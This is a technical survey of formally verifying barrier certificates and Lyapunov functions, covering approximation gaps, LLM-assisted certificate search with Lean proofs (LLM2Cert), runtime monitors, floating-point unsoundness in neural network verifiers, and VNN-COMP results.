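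Suppose that dx/dt = sin x, the initial states lie between 1 and 2, the unsafe states lie between 3.1 and 4, and h = 3 − x. If sin x is replaced with the polynomial x − x³/6, the velocity at the boundary state x = 3 is −1.5, so h appears to rise at a rate of 1.5 and passes the check. The true velocity there is sin 3 ≈ 0.14, so h falls. A trajectory from x = 2 crosses the boundary and reaches the unsafe states after about 3.4 time units.

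An error bound prevents this. For x ≥ 0, sin x is at least x − x³/6 and at most x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. At x = 3 the velocity therefore lies between −1.5 and 0.525, and a checker that allows for the whole range can't accept h. The Taylor expansions in the bound-propagation papers include such an error term.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) describes no such term. A language model proposes barriers and controllers for 100 systems. A second stage tests each proposal at 5,000 sampled states and then calls an SMT solver, using "Taylor approximations when necessary". With Claude Sonnet 4, the paper reports valid certificates for 90 of the 100.

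One of the printed certificates is for a system with four state variables and a sine term. With the sign converted, it is h = 4 − |x|², and the proposed controller cancels most of the sine. This certificate is valid. Using only |sin x₁| ≤ |x₁|, one can show by hand that dh/dt is at least 21 everywhere on the boundary, so no reasonable approximation error could matter. For a certificate with a small margin, one would need an error bound to show that the error doesn't matter.

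When the equations of motion are unknown, engineers can fit a network to recorded data and verify the barrier for the network. Suppose that the fitted velocity differs from the true one by at most ε at every boundary state, and that the gradient of h has length at most M there. Then the fitted and true values of dh/dt differ by at most Mε, so a proof that dh/dt > Mε for the fitted network also proves that dh/dt is positive for the machine. In the running example, dh/dt is 0.375 on the boundary and M is 1, so any ε below 0.375 is small enough, which allows a fairly poor fit. Finding a valid ε is difficult because the average error on test data doesn't bound the largest error, and bounding the largest error requires a Lipschitz constant for a system whose equations are unknown.

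A barrier without a margin can still give some protection. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to perturbed equations of motion. If the fitted system satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh on both sides of the boundary, the true system satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh − Mε, so it can't leave the slightly larger set h ≥ −Mε/γ. With h = 0.5 − |x|, γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the larger set is |x| ≤ 0.625, which still excludes unsafe states that begin at 0.7.

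### Restoring the exact conditions

In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to undo these changes. They collected 233 entries, 133 from fifteen papers and 100 from BarrierBench, and removed duplicates, close variants and systems that were simpler than they looked. This left 80 systems, including one from a textbook. They added 11 harder versions of these and 14 new systems with five to ten state variables. The resulting benchmark, DynaCertBench, has 105 problems, 67 about barriers and 38 about Lyapunov functions.

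The selection also matters for interpreting BarrierBench's 90%. Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the benchmark's 100 systems, and none of the nine with five or more variables. They dropped 54 because feedback cancelled the nonlinear terms or because the extra state variables added no difficulty.

The appendix gives the original and the restated problem for each system. Of the 29 Lyapunov problems taken from the literature, 21 originally left out a ball around the resting point, with radii from 0.01 to 0.4. None of the 51 barrier problems did. The appendix lists Taylor approximations for four BarrierBench systems. These are all the retained systems that contain a sine or cosine and that BarrierBench had counted as solved. DynaCertBench includes the omitted balls and uses the original sines and cosines instead of the approximations.

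It keeps some restrictions to a box. In its 54 safety problems, a system counts as safe if no trajectory reaches an unsafe state while remaining in X. In 40 of them, X is the whole space, so no trajectory can leave it. The other 14 have a bounded X, and under this definition the rotating system above would count as safe. The 13 problems about invariant sets are stricter, because the whole set h ≥ 0 must lie inside X.

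One of the stability problems keeps a more serious restriction. Its equations are

dx₁/dt = −x₁

dx₂/dt = −2x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂² + x₃

dx₃/dt = −x₃ − 1.5x₂

and the check covers only states where all three variables are non-negative. When x₃ reaches zero while x₂ is positive, x₃ keeps falling and the trajectory leaves the checked region. The Lyapunov theorem needs a full neighbourhood of the origin, so it doesn't apply. The origin is in fact stable, because x₁² + x₂² + x₃² falls at every other state in a small ball around it, but proving the listed conditions would not establish that.

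### What a proof in Lean establishes

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person or another program. Doll and Shames (2026) explain how this check works in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*. Lean represents a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. A small program called the kernel confirms that the term has the right type. Even an unreliable tool may search for the proof, because the kernel rejects a faulty result.

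One Lean library contains general theorems about stability, and *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites two more Lean projects on control theory from the same year. Researchers had earlier proved individual stability theorems in the proof assistants Rocq and Isabelle. The systems KeYmaera X and VeriDrone also handle moving machines, but they pass some steps to SMT solvers, and KeYmaera X also uses Mathematica. Their users therefore have to trust those programs too.

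Doll and Shames warn that Lean checks theorems but does not guarantee that definitions are correct. A small change to a definition can make a wrong statement provable. For a barrier, someone still has to read the definition of "safe" and the formulas for the dynamics. Adding "while remaining in X" to the definition makes a Lean proof establish less, even though the proof is just as rigorous.

### How LLM2Cert settles a condition

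LLM2Cert, Cao and colleagues' program, gives a language model the equations and the sets and asks it for a formula for the certificate, plus a controller if the system has inputs. It tests the proposal on about 5,000 samples and discards it if any sample violates a condition. Otherwise, it holds the formula fixed and splits the problem into separate conditions. For each condition, it accepts either an unsat answer from an SMT solver or a proof that the Lean kernel has checked. If the solver returns delta-sat or times out, LLM2Cert sends the condition to Lean unchanged.

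Their worked example is

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

where both inputs must stay between −1 and 1. The initial states lie within 0.6 of the origin, the unsafe states lie within 1 of the point (2, 2), and X is the whole plane. The model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² with u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). Solvers confirmed the input limits and the signs of h. For the derivative on the boundary, the solver cvc5 ran out of time, and the same language model wrote a Lean proof. The proof starts from the identity

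dh/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the boundary, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1. The first two terms are then at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most 0.5 in absolute value and its coefficient is at most 1.4, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. Therefore dh/dt ≥ 0.3.

The first two attempts at this proof failed, one because of a wrong lemma name and the other because of wrong syntax. The model then used the Lean compiler's error messages to write a third version that passed. Of 26 conditions whose first Lean proof failed, the model repaired one proof when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given the raw compiler output, and 21 when the program also organised the errors and looked up matching lemmas.

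### What it verified

LLM2Cert verified certificates for 81 of the 105 problems, including 45 of the 54 safety problems and 7 of the 13 about invariant sets. To test the checkers independently of the search, Cao and colleagues fixed the 81 certificates and ran each checker alone, with a limit of 15 minutes per condition. SMT solvers proved every condition for 59 certificates, and Lean did so for 64. The SMT solvers verified the certificates for all 41 polynomial systems, so the 22 they did not verify all involve non-polynomial functions.

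The figure of 22 partly reflects how the queries were written. In the worked example, dReal supports the cosine but could not run, because X is the whole plane and dReal needs finite ranges. Every state with h = 0 has both variables between −1 and 1, so adding those ranges to the query would not change its meaning. Since dh/dt is at least 0.3 on the boundary and δ was 0.001, a δ-complete solver would then eventually have to return unsat. Lean proved a condition that cvc5 had not proved in 30 seconds, but existing solvers could also have proved it.

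Cao and colleagues also ran each of five older pipelines on the problems it supports. They first counted the certificates that each pipeline accepted by its own criteria, then rechecked those certificates under the exact conditions.

| Pipeline | Problems supported | Accepted on its own terms | Accepted under exact conditions | LLM2Cert, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials with Z3 | 8 | 0 | – | 8 |
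| FOSSIL 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Neural barriers with linear bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with dReal | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SynNLF (sum-of-squares programming) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 | 40 |

Eight of the 19 certificates failed the recheck, but this doesn't show that they are false. Four of the eight, three of them from FOSSIL, ended in delta-sat, which is inconclusive. The excluded ball may well have been put back, which would produce delta-sat even for a perfect Lyapunov function. The other four came from SynNLF, which also searches for Lyapunov functions. All four neural barriers from the method of Vertovec and colleagues passed.

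FOSSIL's low score should also be read with caution, because its results probably depend heavily on settings chosen for each problem. The benchmark contains 17 systems from the two FOSSIL papers, and the appendix lists all 17 as verified in those papers by dReal or Z3. In this comparison, FOSSIL verified only eight systems in total.

### What remains to be trusted

Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that the certificate conditions imply safety or stability, but they mostly relied on SMT solvers to show that the conditions hold. The 81 certificates have 296 conditions, of which solvers settled 253 and Lean settled 43. Lean proved none of the conditions for 52 of the certificates. LLM2Cert accepts a solver's unsat answer without requiring a proof that Lean's kernel could check, so a solver error could let a false certificate through.

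The run with Lean alone offers stronger evidence. It produced Lean proofs of every condition for 64 certificates, including 37 of the 45 for safety problems, and these proofs need no SMT solver. They took almost ten minutes per certificate on average, compared with about four seconds for the solvers where those succeeded.

The larger limitation is that the certificates are short formulas. The worked example needs four lines of algebra because h is quadratic. A trained ReLU network may have thousands of linear regions on its boundary, and these results don't show that a language model could write a Lean proof for such a network. LLM2Cert avoids having to check a learned network by using formulas instead. This is sensible for systems where a simple formula exists, and the 52 verified barrier problems suggest that such systems are common in the literature.

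### Checking only the states ahead

In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) keep the neural network and shrink the region they check instead. At each observation, a monitor running alongside the machine computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach within a short time, and checks the certificate there. If the check fails, the monitor triggers a backup controller. Unlike a fixed box, this region moves with the machine, so a trajectory can't leave it unnoticed.

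Suppose observations come every s seconds and the backup controller needs T seconds' warning. A check that starts at time t finishes before t + s, and its result must stay valid until the next result arrives, which may be as late as t + 2s. Each check must therefore cover the 2s + T seconds after it starts. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is then sound, provided the predicted region contains every reachable state, the checker is correct on that region, and every check finishes within s seconds.

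The monitor was tested on one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. SEEV, which searches the whole boundary, was run on the same ReLU barriers.

| Network | SEEV on the whole boundary | Runs with a warning, 4 s ahead | Runs with a warning, 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
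| 8 layers of 16 | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

Across 323 runs from random starting states, the monitor found violations in the network that SEEV could not settle, and it took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. The theorem, however, holds only if every check finishes in time, which an average doesn't guarantee. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may slow down near the boundary, where more linear regions come into reach, and that a warning there may come too late for the backup controller.

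The tested version also checks less than the theorem describes. It examines the certificate only if the predicted region contains an unsafe state. Otherwise it reports no problem. That report is correct for the next few seconds, but the machine may already have left the set h ≥ 0. When the checker examines the certificate, it starts from one point on the boundary and moves to neighbouring linear regions, so, like SEEV, it can miss a separate piece of the boundary.

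The monitor treats the controller as a black box and uses only the limits on its inputs. To protect an unknown controller, the derivative condition would have to hold for every input within those limits, not just for one of them.

Henzinger and colleagues motivate the method by noting that a grid along a single trajectory avoids the exponential growth of a grid over a d-dimensional box. But the trajectory isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to cover every state the machine might reach, and that region can also have up to d dimensions. The saving comes from keeping the region small, so the saving shrinks as the monitor predicts further ahead and the region grows.

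## Rounding errors and bugs in the verifiers

The theorems about barriers concern real numbers, but a computer usually keeps only about 7 or 16 significant digits and rounds after every operation. This rounding, or an ordinary bug, can make a program accept a false certificate even when its method is sound.

### One sum, two gaps

A 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 binary digits, so just beyond 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) the format can represent only even whole numbers. The numbers −2⁵³, −1, −1 and 2⁵³ sum to −2, but a computer that adds them in this order gets 0. −2⁵³ − 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rounding rule picks −2⁵³. The second −1 is lost in the same way, and adding 2⁵³ leaves 0. If the computer adds the two −1s first, every step is exact and the result is −2.

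Suppose this sum is a verifier's lower bound on dh/dt. A verifier that ignores rounding in its own arithmetic may compute 0 when the true value is −2, and so wrongly accept the inequality dh/dt ≥ 0. It can avoid this error by computing a range, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up at each step. Adding the terms in the first order then gives a range from −4 to 0, which contains the true value.

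Suppose that the sum is the value of h at an unsafe state, and that a chip evaluates h while the machine runs. A careful verifier that adds the two −1s first gets a range containing only −2, and correctly proves that h < 0. A chip that adds in the other order gets 0 and treats the state as safe. The proof is about the mathematical function, and the chip computes a slightly different one. On hardware that splits a sum among many processors, the order can change from one run to the next.

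### Eight verifiers and a digit classifier

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested eight verifiers on this second gap. They altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that, depending on the precision or the order of addition, it works normally on some computers (98.11% accuracy) but misclassifies almost everything on others (0.11%). For each of the first 100 images in a standard test set, the verifiers had to determine whether a small change to the image could alter the network's answer. The correct result for every altered network was that none of the images was robust to such a change.

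Beta-CROWN, one of the methods in alpha-beta-CROWN, scored 97% on the original network and on all but one of the altered networks, so it did not detect the change in those altered networks.

| What the network's behaviour depends on | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 8 of 8 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 8 of 8 |

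The beta-CROWN software ignores rounding, but accounting for it didn't solve the problem either. MIPVerify, which rounds its intervals outwards, missed three of the four networks. DeepPoly and DeepZ, which add error terms for rounding, missed two. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen because outward rounding always encloses the exact value, but is certain to enclose the value the chip computes only if the verifier adds in the same order as the chip.

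The network in the hardest version behaved normally in all eight computing environments they tried, so that result is weaker than it looks. They argue that a verifier should still cover every order of operations that could occur. They also acknowledge that their altered networks contain very large weights, which are easy to spot and very unlikely to come from ordinary training.

### From classifiers to barriers

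Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in ordinary networks too. The certifier under test computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so only rounding in the network could make it wrong. Murray did find pairs of images that the network classified differently although the certificate ruled this out. The distance between the images in a pair depended on the precision:

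| Precision of the network | Distance between the two images |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4·10⁻⁴ to 9·10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4·10⁻⁸ to 2·10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5·10⁻¹⁵ |

A search of the three ordinary 32-bit networks found no false certificates at the distances researchers usually certify, from 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the networks to magnify their rounding errors. At the same distances, the certifier now issued false certificates for at least 24 of 9,549 certified digit images and at least 370 (7.9%) of the certified colour photographs. The altered digit network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. Rounding in an ordinary network is therefore harmless if the margin is reasonable, but a proof about real numbers doesn't show whether a network has been altered in this way.

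Unlike a classifier, a barrier certificate may never run on a chip. A proof that h meets the three conditions establishes that the system is safe, even if nothing ever evaluates h. The chip runs the controller, so for a closed-loop system the second gap concerns the controller network. It also concerns h if a filter evaluates h during operation to correct the inputs, and the verifier's own arithmetic matters in every case.

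On the boundary, where h is zero by definition, the margin that matters is that of dh/dt. In the running example that margin is 0.375, so even 16-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. In the rotating system with h = 1 − x² − y², dh/dt is zero everywhere, so the slightest outward error breaks the condition. A trained barrier's margin can fall anywhere between these two cases, and a low training loss doesn't show how large it is.

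A rounding error of e in h also moves the computed boundary by roughly e divided by the slope of h. A verifier that lists boundary boxes must therefore include those where the computed value of h comes close to zero but doesn't reach it.

Nagumo's theorem also doesn't apply to a controller that runs in floating point. The controller's output jumps from one representable value to the next, so the closed-loop dynamics are not locally Lipschitz, as the theorem requires. A margin solves this for a differentiable h. If h rises throughout a band around the boundary for every input within the rounding error of the exact output, no sequence of such inputs can carry the state out of the safe set.

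### Tolerances in optimisers

Mixed-integer optimisers also tolerate small errors by design. By default, Gurobi accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶. In a violation query this tolerance is mostly harmless because, like δ in dReal, it can only cause extra rejections.

However, a tolerance on optimality can cause serious errors. Suppose the lowest value of dh/dt is found by minimising −5·10⁻⁷·s over s between 0 and 1,000. The true minimum is −0.0005, at s = 1,000. At s = 0, raising s lowers the value at a rate of only 5·10⁻⁷. This is below the optimiser's tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the optimiser may stop there and report a minimum of 0.

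The spacecraft certificate h of Mandal and colleagues must rise by at least 10⁻⁷ per step, and their solver used Gurobi. If the computed rise were off by 10⁻⁶, ten times the required rise, a certificate that actually falls by up to 9·10⁻⁷ per step could pass. The proof that the craft eventually docks would then fail. Safety would suffer less, because h would need more than 1,000 steps to fall by 0.001, so a small gap between its values at the initial and unsafe states would protect a short mission. Requiring a rise of 10⁻⁴ would leave far more room for such errors, if training can find such a certificate.

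Szász and colleagues also ran the verifiers on a network that Zombori and colleagues had built in 2021 to trigger numerical errors in a verifier. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which rely on optimisation, gave wrong results on it, but beta-CROWN in 64-bit arithmetic, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ did not.

### Wrong answers in competitions

A yearly competition gives broader evidence of how often verifiers go wrong. Tools check properties of networks, earning 10 points for each correct answer and losing 150 for each wrong one. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they look for errors where tools disagree. A tool that reports a property false must supply a counterexample, which the organisers test by running the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that reported the property true was wrong.

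In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) count 62 wrong answers or missing counterexamples among seven tools. SobolBox had 55, NeuralSAT five and CORA two. SobolBox decides that a property holds by sampling and local search, so it can miss violations even when its code has no bugs.

The organisers also found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶, the total number of errors rose from 62 to 495. NNV's count rose from zero to 19 and PyRAT's from zero to two.

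Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* why this tolerance was a mistake. Loosening a property's constraints creates a different property, so one tool can correctly prove the original while another finds a valid counterexample to the loosened version. In such cases, a δ-complete solver may return either answer. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample has to satisfy the input constraints exactly. If its output misses the output constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample against other tools.

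Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The table shows six of them, with their results on the main set of benchmarks.

| Tool | Properties settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column includes both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only false proofs make a verifier unsound. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck's developers had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months, and it came second overall with no penalties.

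Comparing tools can't reveal an error if no tool finds a counterexample, so the competition also includes problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Alpha-beta-CROWN's only penalty came from SoundnessBench, which the tool's own team had proposed. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on that benchmark.

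The benchmark closest to this subject is cersyve. Each of its 12 networks combines a learned safety certificate with a controller and the dynamics of a system with two to six state variables. The tools have to decide whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout a bounded set of states. Six certificates passed and six failed. Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN decided all 12 without a penalty, while Agate received six penalties and nnenum received one.

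This is encouraging, although it covers only 12 small networks. Counterexamples confirm all six failures, but the only evidence for the six successes is the tools' own proofs and the fact that nobody has found a violation. The networks also contain only ReLU neurons, so they can only approximate any curved dynamics, which leads to the problems described in the previous section.

### Checking the code itself

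An engineer could avoid the gap between the mathematical function and what the chip computes by verifying the code that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of C code, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers had established the right answers in advance. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the problems, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong.

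The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh made little difference. For now, this approach is much less reliable than proving a property of the mathematical network and bounding the rounding error separately.

In one of their examples, rounding reverses the direction in which a function changes. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), rises everywhere, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number halfway between two representable ones, and the computer rounds it up. The denominator therefore grows proportionally more than the numerator, and the result falls. The true slope is about 0.004, but the one computed from these two outputs is −0.021. A check of condition 3 should therefore compute the gradient from a formula, with bounds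 on the rounding error, rather than from the difference between two nearby outputs.

### Outward rounding and larger margins

Interval solvers such as dReal guard against rounding errors by rounding outwards. FOSSIL and similar tools already apply this to learned barriers by using dReal. In 64-bit arithmetic, outward rounding has little effect, because each operation widens a range by about one part in 10¹⁶, while the δ in published barrier checks is 10⁻⁶ or more. The effect is larger at lower precision. In Murray's tests, GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for rounding on graphics cards, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks when it ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

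To cover the chip as well, a check needs a margin larger than the chip's rounding error. A standard bound says that adding n numbers, in any order, gives an error of at most about

(n − 1)·u·S,

where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic or 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. For the four numbers at the start of this section, the bound is 3·2⁻⁵³·2⁵⁴ = 6. The computed sum could therefore lie anywhere from −8 to 4, and a verifier that uses this bound can't certify that the chip will get a negative number.

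For 64 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, the bound on the rounding error of their sum is about 4·10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 7·10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of addition with the most extreme result is NP-hard. This bound is looser but covers every order, so a verifier can use it without finding the most extreme one, provided that the engineer knows the chip's precision.

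The margin has to appear in the violation query. With a margin η, the solver searches the boundary for a state where dh/dt ≤ η, and an "unsat" result proves that dh/dt > η everywhere on the boundary. This check also rejects valid barriers with smaller margins, and no positive η would work for the rotating system. Zhao and colleagues used margins in training but not in their query, so their proofs don't show how much rounding the systems can tolerate.

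### Proofs that another program can check

If a solver records the reasons for its answer, a much simpler program can check them, which guards against bugs in the solver. The dReal proofs that Gao describes are records of this kind. In the running example, the record would contain the six boxes that cover X and a reason for discarding each one. The box from 0.45 to 0.675 is discarded because dh/dt is at least 0.45 − 0.675³ = 0.142453125 there. A checker can confirm this in exact fractions, without any information about how the solver found the boxes.

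The drawback of such a record is its length. Vertovec and colleagues' hardest barrier needed more than three million regions, and a checker would have to confirm a reason for every region in the final cover. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a long-term goal for the competition, and LLM2Cert does not require them from its solvers either.

A proof record removes the need to trust the solver's search and arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the chip computes the function in the query.

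### Certifying the network as it runs

Murray handles the chip's rounding by adding it to a Lipschitz check. Suppose the network's preferred class leads another class by m on the chip, and rounding changes this lead by at most d anywhere within distance r of the input. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact lead, then

- the exact lead at the input is at least m − d,
- the exact lead at any nearby input is at least m − d − L·r, and
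- the chip's lead at that nearby input is at least m − 2d − L·r.

The classification therefore cannot change if m > L·r + 2d. Murray derives a bound on the rounding from the network's weights and the size of its inputs, after checking that no number becomes too large for the format. The check takes milliseconds per input. It certifies only slightly fewer images than a check that ignores rounding, except on the colour photographs. The loss there is larger, but measuring the network in 64-bit arithmetic recovers most of it. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that carries out the check has no such proof.

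The method could strengthen the grid checks described earlier. To check the signs of h, a grid check would need a margin of L·r + d at each point, or L·r + 2d if a filter also evaluates h on the chip. Condition 3 would need further work, because dh/dt contains the gradient and the dynamics, while Murray's theory bounds rounding only in a network's outputs. The theory also excludes tanh and sigmoid, whose computed values are rounded. Murray tested the method only on classifiers.

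*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related risk that a network can change on its way from the training program to the verifier. An export tool may miss part of a program's behaviour or interpret an operation differently, and the verifier then proves something about the wrong network. In TorchLean, the engineer defines the network inside Lean. The software turns this definition into a graph of elementary operations, which it can evaluate with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. An outside verifier may propose bounds on the network's output, but Lean checks them against this graph before accepting them.

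George and colleagues tested TorchLean on examples that include "control-style safety," which is closer to barriers than Murray's classifiers are. TorchLean's proofs do not cover the code that runs on graphics cards, which it treats as an outside component. An engineer who runs a controller on such a card still has to trust that code or bound its errors separately.
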